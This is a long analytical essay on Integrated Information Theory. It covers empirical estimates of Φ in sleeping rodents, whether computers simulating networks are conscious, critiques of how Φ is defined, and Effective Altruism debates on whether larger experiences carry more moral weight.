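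In the mice, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds. At that setting it was lower in NREM sleep than in waking (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Onoda plots the Φ values but doesn't state the fall in ibits or as a percentage. The statistics suggest a moderate effect, since whether the mouse was awake, in NREM or in REM sleep accounted for about a fifth of the variation in Φ within animals. When Onoda shuffled the order of the neural states, Φ dropped almost to zero, so it depended on their order.

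During NREM sleep, the cortex repeatedly goes quiet for about 175 milliseconds at a time. Φ fell sharply at the start of these silences and rose again at the end. The transition probabilities of NREM sleep gave quiet states a lower Φ than active ones. In IIT, silence alone does not imply a low Φ, as the inactive ring and grids show.

The results support IIT's prediction less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Neurons fire less in NREM sleep, so Onoda randomly deleted spikes until the firing rates were equal in all three conditions. In the mice, the difference in Φ between waking and NREM sleep was then no longer significant, but Φ was still significantly lower in REM sleep than in waking. This fits poorly with the prediction, since REM is the stage with the most vivid dreams.

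In the rats, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in waking or REM sleep with time windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, but lower with windows between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Onoda based the main comparison on windows of 240 to 280 milliseconds, around the peak for REM sleep. Φ was clearly lower in NREM than in REM sleep, even with equal firing rates (p = 0.004). The difference between NREM sleep and waking was much less certain (p = 0.049), and correcting for the three comparisons among conditions would raise the p-value to about 0.15.

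Under IIT, a researcher could not choose the window this way, because the right grain is the one with the highest φ_s. IIT also requires each pooled unit to be integrated in its own right, which seems unlikely for neurons assigned at random. In the mice, layers and random groups gave similar results. Onoda treats this as a sign of robustness, but it may instead mean that the fall in Φ reflects a general change in cortical activity rather than the causal structure that IIT associates with experience.

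The transition probabilities are another weak point. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, say that researchers should ideally obtain them by intervening on a system, but Onoda only observed which states followed which. Two unconnected groups of neurons can appear to influence each other if they respond one after the other to the same signal from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

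We can also infer almost nothing from these values about how large a mouse's Φ is. The Φ of four on–off units can't exceed about 2.8 × 10^5 ibits, whatever brain they come from. The four groups also interact with many unrecorded neurons, so they are probably not a complex, and in that case their Φ is not an amount of consciousness according to IIT.

### Averaging a quantity that grows this fast

An average over time is manageable with only four units, but in larger networks a few moments could determine it almost entirely. If a complex were a 20-unit exclusive-or ring for one second each year and a 13-unit ring for the rest of the year, its Φ, by the earlier estimates, would be about 2 × 10^66 during that second and 2 × 10^28 at all other times. The average for the year would be about 6 × 10^58, and almost all of it would come from that one second.

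The choice of average can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one system spends half its time at a Φ of 10^20 and half at 10^30, while another stays at 10^28. The first system's arithmetic mean is 50 times higher than the second's. But averaging the logarithms, which gives the typical order of magnitude, makes the second 1,000 times higher than the first. IIT defines Φ for a system in one state at a time, so it does not specify which average to use.

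Measurement error makes this worse, because a rare state with a very high Φ could dominate the ordinary average, and its transition probabilities would be estimated from the fewest observations.

### The conjecture about the cortex

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that the densely connected lattice of units in the posterior-central cortex has a "hyper-astronomical" Φ. They expect the cerebellum, much of the prefrontal cortex and computers to break down into many small complexes, each with a very low Φ. With a gap this large, they could accept that simple systems may have a trace of consciousness without treating that trace as comparable to a human experience.

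Nobody has calculated Φ for the posterior cortex or shown that it forms a single complex. Onoda mentions an earlier brain-imaging study, done with colleagues, in which Φ fell in the posterior cortex during NREM sleep but did not change significantly in prefrontal networks. The result loosely fits the conjecture but does not show that Φ is large anywhere. Onoda suspects that brain imaging is too coarse to detect changes in the frontal cortex.

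A small system can have a "hyper-astronomical" Φ. The estimated Φ of an exclusive-or ring of 40 units is about 10^256, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The human cortex surely has enough neurons, but it is uncertain whether enough of them, or of the larger units they form, belong to one complex. Noise and redundancy both make it harder for a large system to form one complex, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that too much of either would break it into pieces.

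If a few dozen suitably connected units can have a Φ of 10^256, the other half of the conjecture requires that the cerebellum contain no such group. The cerebellum's apparent division into independent zones makes a very large complex unlikely, but it does not rule out a complex of 40 units within a single zone.

### A computer that simulates four units

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, argued that a simulated brain would not be conscious, for the same reason that a simulated star does not bend space around the computer. The computer's own circuits have real causes and effects, however, and anyone applying IIT has to assess those.

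Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, made this assessment for a very small computer. They started with a target network of four on–off units and designed a computer of 117 units that simulates it exactly. Marshall and colleagues describe how the computer works:

- Four data registers hold the present state of the simulated units.
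- Other registers hold the program, a table of which state follows which.
- A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, uses this table to find the next state.
- Buffer units store the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer goes through the same sequence of states as the target indefinitely, but it takes eight updates for each of the target's steps.

The four target units form a single complex with many distinctions and relations, and a high Φ for its size. The whole computer has a φ_s of zero and breaks down into 24 complexes, each with few distinctions and a Φ of at most 6 ibits. In IIT, these Φ values would belong to 24 separate and extremely simple subjects, so they do not add up to one larger consciousness.

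Such a computer fragments because its parts interact through a few central components, and some parts may send signals without receiving any. A clock that controls every register but receives no input from them would by itself reduce φ_s to zero.

Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target with four units that follow a different rule. The new target had a substantially different Φ-structure, but the structures in the computer remained simple and much the same. Changing the program changes which memory units are ON, but not how the hardware is connected.

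Marshall and colleagues argue that extending the computer with more transistors in the same arrangement would create more small complexes without adding units to the existing ones. Doubly exponential growth depends on the number of units in one complex, so even a billion complexes with 6 ibits each would not produce it.

By the same reasoning, running a larger AI model would not raise Φ. The links between artificial neurons are numbers in memory, which the processor retrieves and multiplies. A larger model needs more memory and more processing steps, but its artificial neurons are not units that act directly on one another. On this view, a chip contains the same kinds of small complexes whether it runs a spreadsheet or a model with a trillion stored numbers.

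This inference is sound for any machine that shares the computer's bottlenecks, but the exact calculation covers only 117 units. It also does not show that digital parts must have a low Φ. An engineer could add a ring of 20 exclusive-or gates to a chip, and if the ring were a complex, its Φ would be about 10^66 under the 2023 definition of φ_s. The claim about ordinary computers therefore holds only if they contain no such circuit, even by accident.

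Marshall and colleagues exempt neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the parallel connections of a nervous system, and plan to analyse a model of one. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

Under the 2025 definition of φ_s, neither the target nor the computer in the original comparison has any integrated information as a system, because both are deterministic. Marshall and colleagues plan to add noise to the neuromorphic computer and to the network it simulates. Until someone also repeats the original comparison with noise, the contrast between a high-Φ target and a low-Φ computer holds only for the 2023 theory.

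### Computation or hardware

Computational functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. They can accept the entire calculation and still conclude that IIT is wrong about consciousness.

A well-known argument for their view comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person would behave the same throughout and never report any change. It is hard to believe that their experience could fade while everything they thought and said about it stayed the same. A defender of IIT can agree about this case, because parts connected in the same way as the neurons could preserve the Φ-structure. The argument applies less well to replacing the whole brain with a program on one central processor.

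In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on a system's own organisation, not on how an observer interprets it. But they object that treating a computer's hardware elements as its units is already an observer's choice. A better unit might be a mixture of many hardware variables that captures the system's organisation more faithfully.

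Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the elements of Findlay's computer into larger "macro" units also fails to reproduce the target's structure, partly because the bottlenecks remain. For example, the multiplexer helps to update all four simulated units, so it cannot belong exclusively to any one of them. However, Kanai and Ma's mixtures could overlap in ways that ordinary groups can't. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that IIT could in principle be applied to such units, but nobody seems to have tried.

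Their other disagreement is about exclusion, the requirement that a physical system be conscious at only one grain. Without it, the small complexes in the hardware would not prevent a simulation from having an experience at a coarser grain. Kanai and Ma do not claim that exclusion is false or that present computers are conscious, and they have no rule of their own for choosing the grain. Their objection therefore gives little positive reason to think a simulation is conscious, but it shows that IIT's conclusion depends on more than the measured facts about the circuit.

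The choice between these views matters in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* combines several theories in an illustrative model of whether current language models are conscious, and gets probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending largely on which level of description is assumed to matter. These figures show how sensitive the answer is to the starting assumptions, and are not estimates of the true probability.

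### Does a brain have a Φ at all?

Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT's formulas do not give a unique Φ for a brain or any other realistic physical system, so better recordings and faster computers would not be enough to determine it.

Part of the problem is that IIT needs the probability of each next state given only the present one, but the next state of a real system, as researchers usually describe it, also depends on its past. Suppose a neuron always stays silent for two steps after firing, and from then on fires with probability 1/2 at each step. If it is silent now, the probability that it fires next is 0 if it fired one step ago and 1/2 otherwise.

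In a long recording of this neuron, a third of the silent moments come directly after it fires, so on average a silent moment leads to firing with probability 1/3. But IIT treats all states as equally likely, regardless of how often they occur. Weighting the neuron's two possible previous states equally changes the probability to 1/4. These different transition probabilities can give different values of Φ.

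Barrett and colleagues argue that treating every possible past history as equally likely would not always help, because the result does not always settle on a stable value as the histories get longer. IIT requires a search over all grains, so they argue that even one grain with this kind of memory leaves the whole procedure undefined.

In Findlay's computer, for example, the four data registers hold each state for eight updates, so one cannot tell from the registers alone whether they are about to change. Describing them only once every eight updates solves this, but IIT requires comparing that grain with the others before selecting it.

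Continuous quantities, such as a neuron's voltage, cause another difficulty. The voltage can take any value in a range with no precise limits, and infinitely many values across an unlimited range cannot all be treated as equally likely. One could divide the voltage into a finite number of levels, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that Φ would stay bounded as the levels became finer. The general upper bound does not settle this, since it rises with the logarithm of the number of states per unit. Barrett and colleagues think IIT may need to be reformulated in terms of continuous fields, the basis of current fundamental physics.

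A defender could answer the memory problem by starting from the finest physical grain. If the present state determined the probabilities at that grain, a fixed rule could derive them for every coarser grain. This would work for an idealised circuit of gates, but for a brain it assumes a finest level with discrete units and states. Barrett and colleagues say physics has no such level at any observable scale.

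IIT's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi treat the difficulty as mainly practical. They cite the problem of finding transition probabilities at the right grain and the enormous number of combinations to check, and note that physicists also use approximations when exact calculations are impossible. Marshall and colleagues add that one can read an artificial system's transition probabilities from its design. Neither point explains what the exact value would be for a system with memory.

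### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues distinguish approximations from proxies. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's when engineers calculate a rocket's path, because both theories give an answer and we can put an upper bound on the difference between them. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because it provides some information but no formula connects the two. If Φ is undefined for a brain, a brain measurement can't approximate it.

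This applies to the magnetic-pulse index too, so its clinical success doesn't mean it can place anyone's experiences on a scale of Φ. Barrett and colleagues report that other proposed stand-ins for integrated information often move in opposite directions when the same feature of a model changes.

Onoda's values are exact for the four-unit models and don't rely on a stand-in formula. But nobody can put a limit on the gap between those models and the animals' brains.

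The two sides partly agree about the stand-in formulas. Marshall and colleagues say that researchers have not systematically checked several of them against φ_s, and that these formulas cannot reliably test the theory. The group plans to develop faster estimates, compare them with exact values in small networks and extrapolate the errors to larger ones. For artificial networks with known transition probabilities, this could produce approximations in the strict sense. However, Mayeux warns that networks with very different growth rates can look alike at small sizes, which is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, especially if it is extended from φ_s to Φ.

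## Two proposals that give larger experiences more moral weight

Nobody can calculate Φ for a chicken or a person, but charities and governments still have to decide how much the welfare of different animals counts. Two 2024 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, argue that the usual comparisons give large minds too little weight. One appeals to IIT, and the other starts from features of experience such as the width of the visual field.

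### Ten small brains against one large brain

Macias (2024), in *Super additivity of consciousness*, criticises published estimates of moral weight, meaning how much an animal's interests count compared with a human's. He complains that under these estimates, ten animals with 100-gram brains often count for about as much as one animal with a 1-kilogram brain. He finds this absurd because he thinks consciousness comes from organising matter into larger and more complex structures. On his view, a human brain is by far the most conscious thing one could make from 1.2 kilograms of biological matter.

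Macias starts from the claim that nobody can observe another being's consciousness. People can trust one another's reports because they have similar bodies and can talk, but he thinks our understanding of other minds fades quickly outside the human species. He concludes that a theory of consciousness can only make existing intuitions precise, and he prefers IIT because he thinks it does this openly. He relies on the intuition that consciousness goes with complexity, and he expects its intensity to grow much faster than the number of units in a network, their connections or their speed. He also holds that moral weight depends on this intensity, so one large brain must count for more than ten small ones with the same total mass.

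Macias proposes no formula, but if intensity grew with the square of brain mass, for example, the large brain would have 100 times the intensity of each small one and ten times their total. He wants people to commit to a quantitative hypothesis of this kind before they extend moral concern beyond large vertebrates, even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

IIT supports less of this than Macias assumes. Brain mass outside the complex adds nothing to Φ, and two complexes of the same size can have very different Φ values, as the six-unit copying ring and lattice do. Speed doesn't directly raise Φ, because the formulas give a value for a single state, and that value is the same whether the next update comes after a millisecond or a year.

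The link between consciousness and complexity is also compatible with many ways intensity could grow with brain size. When a reader asked why intensity should grow faster than size, Macias replied that an electron presumably has no experience and that a smaller brain is closer to inanimate matter. If so, intensity starts at zero, but it could then rise steeply and level off, or be nearly at full strength as soon as a brain is conscious at all.

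Macias's view of the evidence makes it hard to choose among these curves. The people whose reports he trusts all have brains of roughly the same size, so their reports can't show how a tenfold difference in mass affects experience. A commenter, CC, challenged his assumption that consciousness has no effects on the physical world, and guessed that most philosophers who reject dualism would disagree with it. If consciousness does affect behaviour, animal behaviour could provide some of the evidence that Macias considers unavailable.

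Macias also concedes that large vertebrates probably feel physical pain about as intensely as humans do, because pain and pleasure are "very simple functions" whose growth may level off. This greatly limits his conclusion, because if pain levels off while the rest of consciousness keeps growing, the total amount of consciousness is a poor guide to how bad a pain is.

### How large an experience is

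In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) argues that experiences differ in size as well as in hedonic intensity, which is how strongly good or bad they feel. He argues that a larger experience contains more welfare than a smaller one of equal intensity. By "experience" he means everything a subject feels at one moment, including sights, sounds, bodily sensations and thoughts. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in how good or bad experiences feel, and Trammell thinks many of them wrongly take it to depend only on intensity.

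Trammell's main analogy is the visual field. If a surgeon restores sight to a woman's blind eye, she sees everything she saw before and more, and the things she could already see don't shrink to make room. He thinks the same can be true of the whole field of experience. Someone who has just lost an arm, and whose brain has not yet adjusted, has a smaller field of bodily sensation than before.

The link to welfare needs two more premises. Different parts of the field can have different hedonic intensities, as when one hand hurts and the other doesn't. And if one part feels better while no part feels worse, the whole experience contains more welfare. Two aching arms are therefore worse than one, even if neither ache is more intense than the single ache would be. In the simplest version, which Trammell favours, one adds up the parts:

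welfare of an experience = sum of the hedonic intensities of its equally sized parts

If a field has ten parts and each has an intensity of −3, the experience has a welfare of −30. A field of twenty such parts has a welfare of −60, although no part feels worse. The argument doesn't depend on this exact rule. Trammell allows that a second aching arm might lower welfare by less than the first.

Trammell tests the idea on split-brain patients, people whose corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, has been surgically cut. He and the philosopher Bob Fischer, who led a project on moral weights at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, agree that the operation produces two streams of experience, each covering half of the body. Fischer holds that each stream can feel nearly as good or bad as the original one could, so putting the patient in an ice bath would be about 1.98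 times as bad as doing the same to someone with an intact brain. Trammell guesses that it would be 0.99 times as bad, because each stream is only about half as large.

If welfare grows as a power of the amount of connected brain, Fischer's figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.01, which makes size almost irrelevant, and Trammell's to about 1.01, which makes welfare nearly proportional to size. Trammell finds it suspicious that cutting a working brain in two should create so much extra value. He suggests that welfare generally grows faster than neuron count, but admits that this intuition may come from a bias towards minds like our own.

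### Is unpleasantness spread out?

Michael St. Jules, a former researcher at Rethink Priorities, raised the most serious objection in the comments. He divides pain into the sensation, its unpleasantness, and the way it pulls attention and motivates a response. The sensation has a location, but he doubts that the unpleasantness is spread out in the same way. The brain appears to use some of the same structures for physical pain, sympathy with someone else's pain, and social rejection, and social rejection may have no location. Attention could direct a person to the burning hand without a separate patch of unpleasantness there.

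Trammell replied that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not the other, and that anyone who calls this an illusion needs strong evidence. St. Jules agreed that it isn't an illusion but attributed the difference between the hands to the sensation. The example of the two aching arms is consistent with both views, because a second ache might add another patch of unpleasantness or raise a single overall level of it. If there is a single overall level, a fly could perhaps reach the same level with a much smaller field of sensation.

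Attention could also limit how much the size of an experience matters. Trammell describes a suggestion from Luisa Rodriguez that attention works like a spotlight smaller than the field it moves across, so once pain fills the spotlight, more pain elsewhere adds little. He finds this possible but doubts he would be indifferent to putting his last arm into an ice bath if the rest of him were already in it.

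Another reader, Camille, was more inclined to give a deafblind person extra weight than less weight, because that person's sense of touch may be much more detailed. Trammell accepted that the brain can compensate for a lost sense, which is why he restricts his example to a recent amputation. His view therefore doesn't imply that people with fewer senses have less welfare.

A commenter named Pablo suggested that size and intensity might be fundamentally the same, with "atoms" of pleasantness or unpleasantness either packed tightly together or spread over a larger area. This would help anyone who wants to measure the amount of feeling in an experience with a single number. Φ is a single number, but it adds up the values of distinctions and relations, most of which may have nothing to do with pleasure or pain.

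### From Φ to welfare

For a higher Φ to mean that more welfare is at stake, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Φ measures something that a subject feels.
2. What it measures is the intensity or extent of the experience.
3. The experience has valence, meaning that it feels good or bad.
4. The strength of this valence depends on the whole Φ-structure, not only on the part that feels good or bad.
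5. One can compare the results between subjects.

Only the first of these is a direct claim of IIT. Albantakis and colleagues describe quality and quantity together as "the nature and amount of intrinsic content", and *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) calls Φ the quantity of "feeling/meaning". These are definitions within the theory, and they don't identify a felt difference that increases with Φ.

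Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that no single scale can order states such as alertness, drowsiness and the minimally conscious state, because they differ along several dimensions. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2022), Andrew Lee replied that the main objections to degrees fail, and that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If IIT is true, its proponents can coherently say that one system is more conscious than another. They still have to explain what "more" means in experience, a question Pautz raised about the grid of gates.

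### Intensity, extent or richness

*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), which covers several versions of the theory, separates the quantity of an experience from its quality, as one separates a vector's length from its direction. Φ is the size of the experience in the mathematical sense, and dividing the experience by Φ leaves its quality. Two experiences could then have the same quality but different quantities.

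In IIT 4.0, the closest thing to making an experience more intense without changing its structure would be to double the strength of every distinction. The strength of every relation would double too, and so would Φ, while the pattern of causes and effects stayed the same. This is the best case for reading Φ as intensity, but it can't explain why Φ becomes so large. In a network of six on–off units, no distinction or relation can be stronger than 36 ibits, so an enormous Φ has to come from an enormous number of distinctions and relations. It therefore reflects a more elaborate structure rather than greater intensity.

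"Richness" is a better word for this. Tononi and Boly argue that every experience is immensely rich, even one of complete darkness and silence. But richness differs from intensity. A severe ache in a dark room is worse than a mild ache during a walk through a crowded market, even though the experience in the market is presumably richer.

Φ might also measure the size of an experience, in Trammell's sense. One commenter on his post noted that Pautz's list of ways in which experiences could come in degrees doesn't seem to include size. An experience with a wider visual field does seem to contain more, so size is at least a coherent interpretation of "amount of consciousness".

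However, Φ behaves very differently from extent. Suppose that doubling the area of a visual canvas also doubled the number of distinctions sharing each unit, from 20 to 40. The number of relations over each unit would rise from about a million to about a trillion. The canvas would be twice as large by any ordinary standard, and the extra relations would not make it look a million times larger. On IIT's own account of space, something like the number of smallest spots would be a better measure of extent than Φ.

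The difference is even clearer in the split-brain case. Trammell asked in the comments whether IIT assigns more consciousness to an intact brain or to its two separated halves. The answer depends on the wiring, but a richly connected whole can have far more. For example, six on–off units can have at most about 1.7 × 10^20 ibits, while two separate networks of three units can have at most about 1,400 combined. If welfare followed Φ, cutting such a network in half could remove almost all the welfare at stake in the ice bath. That is far from Trammell's 0.99 or Fischer's 1.98, and split-brain patients don't generally report that their feelings have almost vanished. A defender of IIT could reply that the half that speaks can't reliably compare the amounts of consciousness before and after the split. But then Φ can change by many orders of magnitude without the subject noticing, which makes it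 a doubtful measure of how much a pain hurts.

### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

Under IIT, an experience doesn't have to feel good or bad. Tononi and Boly class pains among the accidental properties of experience, which some experiences have and others lack. They say experiences without emotion are also conceivable, though perhaps harder to imagine. A complex could therefore have a very high Φ even if nothing in its experience was pleasant or unpleasant. The blank canvas that Haun and Tononi attribute to an inactive grid is a plausible example.

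In principle, researchers could use IIT to account for pain as they have for space, by finding a pattern of distinctions and relations that corresponds to it. Tononi and Boly describe accounts of spatial extension and the flow of time, and mention continuing work on objects, colours and sounds. Until someone identifies the pattern for pain, no one can tell from Φ whether a system is suffering, enjoying itself or neither, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT's measures will ever reveal this.

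Other theories can't simply fill the gap. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, notes that there are relatively few well-developed theories of valenced experience. According to evaluativism, an unpleasant pain represents a condition of the body as bad. According to imperativism, it works like a command, such as "protect this ankle". The agenda leaves open whether anyone can turn such ideas into criteria as specific as those IIT offers for consciousness. Anyone who did so would still have to explain how a judgment or command corresponds to part of a Φ-structure.

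One could avoid the problem by arguing that consciousness matters even without valence. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that one shouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one human. If he is right, a being can have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, without valence.

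Chalmers supports this intuition by considering people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If such people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why removing those faint feelings would make them worthless. If they matter only a fraction as much, people with a narrower emotional range matter less than others, which he also finds monstrous.

One objection is that Vulcans are impossible because wanting something requires some feeling about it. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems for wanting from those for liking, and that people do many mundane things without expecting pleasure. This makes motivation without feeling plausible in particular cases, but it is less clear that a creature with no capacity for feeling could value its goals.

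None of this gives more moral weight to a larger Φ. Chalmers bases his judgment about Vulcans on their thoughts and goals, not on their amount of consciousness. He is much less sure about an example he takes from the philosopher Declan Smithies, a blob on the ocean floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness, though he is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status. The grid of gates is more like this blob than like a Vulcan. Adding gates would expand its blank canvas and raise its Φ, but would not give it thoughts or goals.

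Chalmers also considers valence important. He would not choose to become a Vulcan, and he says affect can make a great difference to a conscious creature's well-being. Whether it is wrong to kill a being is a different question from how badly its life is going, and people often use "moral weight" without distinguishing the two.

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) distinguishes welfare subjects, the beings that can be better or worse off, from welfare goods, the things that make them better off. He argues that being conscious is what makes something a welfare subject, but he doubts that consciousness itself is a welfare good.

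Lee compares degrees of consciousness to mass. Just as anything with a positive amount of mass has mass, however small the amount, a being with any positive degree of consciousness would be a welfare subject. He thinks it is a further question whether the degree matters ethically, and he denies that a more conscious being is more of a welfare subject. On this view, we could infer from a complex's positive Φ that something has welfare, but we couldn't infer from the exact value how much welfare it has.

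### The whole experience or the painful part

According to IIT, each content of an experience is identical to a sub-structure of the experience's Φ-structure, and Tononi and Boly say that a sub-structure's Φ can be used to measure how much meaning it has. If someone eventually finds the sub-structure that corresponds to pain, a natural proposal would be to measure the pain by the Φ of that sub-structure instead of the Φ of the whole experience.

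This would fit Trammell's view better. On his simplest rule, an experience's welfare depends on how much of the experience feels good or bad, and how strongly. Adding neutral parts adds nothing to its welfare, however much they increase its size. A person with a headache who opens a second eye has a larger visual field, but if the extra scenery feels neither good nor bad, the headache is no worse. In the comments, St. Jules similarly doubts that attaching more neutral sensations to the same unpleasantness would make an experience worse.

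Even so, the result depends on where the boundary of the pain lies. For example, suppose 100 equally strong distinctions share a unit, and ten of them belong to a pain. The table compares two ways of counting the relations that belong to the pain.

| Distinctions sharing the unit | Relations among pain distinctions only | Relations with at least one pain distinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, of which 10 belong to the pain | 1,013 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
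| 110, of which 10 belong to the pain | 1,013 | about 1.3 × 10^33 |

The ten new distinctions make no difference to the pain if only the relations among pain distinctions count, but they make it about a thousand times greater if every relation that involves the pain counts. In the second case, the pain accounts for 99.9% of all the relations over that unit. So does any other group of ten distinctions, because almost every large set of distinctions includes at least one member of any such group.

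The narrow count seems more sensible, since an ache shouldn't become a thousand times worse because of extra neutral detail in the background. But adopting it means giving up the idea that the size of the whole mind determines how much is at stake, because a small mind could have a larger pain sub-structure than a large mind. Macias's remark that pain may be a simple function also suggests that the size of the whole mind may not determine this.

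Even under the narrow count, the number of relations within the pain can grow very quickly. If the number of pain distinctions sharing the unit rose from ten to twenty, the relations among them would increase from 1,013 to about a million. Someone would still have to show that the pain with a million relations feels about a thousand times worse than the one with 1,013.

One good reason to consider the wider experience is that the meaning of a pain can affect how bad it is, as when someone fears that a new ache is a symptom of cancer. A theory of welfare should include that fear. But the fear is itself unpleasant, so it can be counted as part of what feels bad without also counting neutral parts of the experience, such as the colour of the wallpaper.

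### Comparing one subject with another

If Φ measured valence, it would have the advantage of a unit, the ibit, and a true zero, which make it meaningful to say that one network has twice the Φ of another. The Global Priorities Institute points out that people's reports of their own well-being don't reliably support such ratio comparisons even among humans, and that comparisons between species face enormous obstacles.

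But the zero of Φ is in the wrong place for this purpose. It marks the absence of consciousness, while the zero of welfare marks the boundary between good and bad. Φ is never negative, so something else must supply the sign. A simple rule would be:

welfare = v × Φ

where v runs from −1 for the worst possible valence to +1 for the best. The rule assumes that a v of −0.5 means the same thing in a fly as in a person, which is most of what an interspecies comparison was supposed to find out. It also assumes that welfare is proportional to Φ instead of, say, to its logarithm. Lee notes that a complete theory of welfare needs a function that turns welfare goods into levels of welfare, and IIT doesn't provide one.

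It is also unclear whether what matters is the absolute amount of feeling or its share of the subject's experience. Trammell discusses Brian Tomasik's argument that a stubbed toe may activate more neural tissue in a person than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, even though the stubbed toe is trivial to the person and the shock overwhelms the fly. Suppose that a pain accounts for 500 of the 1,000 ibits in a small mind and 1,000 of the million ibits in a large one. The large mind's pain is twice as great in absolute terms, but the small mind's pain is 500 times greater as a share of its experience. Trammell prefers the absolute measure and thinks it is less bad to overwhelm a small field of experience than a large one, but this is an ethical judgment that calculating Φ cannot settle.

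Research on animals gives little reason to expect intensity to rise with brain size. Jason Schukraft, who wrote part of Rethink Priorities' series on moral weight, suggested in a 2020 post that intensity might instead fall. An animal that learns slowly may need a stronger pain to learn the same lesson. This is speculative, since a weak pain could be enough if the animal had few competing motives, but a larger brain could go with weaker pains.

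Similar doubts apply to neuron counts, which some people use as a rough measure of moral weight. A Rethink Priorities report objected that this practice assumes more neurons make good and bad experiences more intense. Trammell replies that neurons could instead matter by making experiences larger. His point is fair, but it replaces one unsupported link, between neurons and intensity, with another, between neurons and size. Researchers can at least count neurons, and different assumptions about how welfare grows with neuron count usually give results that differ by far fewer orders of magnitude than estimates of Φ do.

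### Super-beneficiaries

Trammell notes that if welfare grows faster than the size of a mind, artificial minds only slightly larger than human ones could have much greater capacities for welfare. He expects most people to find this unintuitive.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gains far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. If such beings are possible, maximising total welfare might require people to give most of their own resources to super-beneficiaries.

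Many of the routes that Shulman and Bostrom describe do not involve larger or more intense experiences. People could copy digital minds quickly and run them cheaply, so the same resources would support many more lives. Designers could also give these minds preferences that take few resources to satisfy, or a larger share of pleasant moments than humans have.

Running a digital mind faster could fit more experience into each hour. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen considers beings for whom a pain lasting seconds or minutes might resemble one lasting hours or days for us. He finds it intuitive that an experience matters more if it feels longer to the subject, even when its intensity and clock time are the same.

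Two of the routes depend on the intensity of experience or the size of the mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might have a wider hedonic range, with pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. They also consider how the same resources could produce the most welfare, which would be in many tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build larger ones, and in a few giant minds if it grows faster. Macias disagrees with the tables he criticises over the same question, with brain mass in place of computing resources.

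Only the argument from scale would gain much from a link between Φ and welfare. The argument from a wider hedonic range concerns how good the best experiences feel, which a high Φ doesn't establish. The arguments from copying, speed and preferences that take few resources to satisfy don't need the link either. They do require that digital minds have welfare, though, and IIT implies that programs on ordinary computers aren't conscious.

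## Twenty units against forty: welfare comparisons if value follows Φ

This comparison assumes that a ring of 20 exclusive-or units and a ring of 40 both have pleasant experiences with the same valence, and that a higher Φ means more of that pleasure. None of this follows from IIT. The experiences have to be assumed pleasant because, as van der Deijl (2025) points out in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, a being can be conscious and still have a welfare level of zero.

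Even if we grant all this, the comparison depends on the function that turns Φ into welfare. The table shows the results for four functions, with each ring's Φ set to its proved lower bound. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since there is no evidence that a ring of gates enjoys anything.

| Welfare equals | 20-unit ring | 40-unit ring | Ratio | Ratio with estimated Φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
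| Φ | 2.7 × 10^7 | 1.8 × 10^46 | 6.8 × 10^38 | about 5 × 10^189 |
| log₁₀ Φ | 7.4 | 46.3 | 6.2 | about 3.9 |
| log₂ (log₂ Φ) | 4.6 | 7.3 | 1.6 | about 1.25 |
| Φ / (Φ + 10^6) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The function in the last row never exceeds 1. It reaches 0.5 when Φ is 10^6, a value chosen only for illustration.

The lower bounds don't prove that the larger ring has the higher Φ, because the estimated Φ of the 20-unit ring, about 2 × 10^66, is well above the proved bound for the 40-unit ring. The last column therefore uses estimates for both rings. Replacing the bounds with estimates adds about 150 orders of magnitude to the proportional ratio but changes the logarithmic ratio only from 6.2 to 3.9. If welfare is proportional to Φ, comparing welfare requires far better estimates of Φ than anyone has.

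### One large ring or many small ones

If welfare is proportional to Φ, one 40-unit ring has vastly more welfare than two 20-unit rings, which have a total Φ of 5.4 × 10^7. Matching the 40-unit ring would take 6.8 × 10^38 of the small rings, or about 1.4 × 10^40 units. That is roughly 2 × 10^19 times the number of neurons in all living people. If we use the estimated values of Φ instead, the small rings needed would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by more than 100 orders of magnitude.

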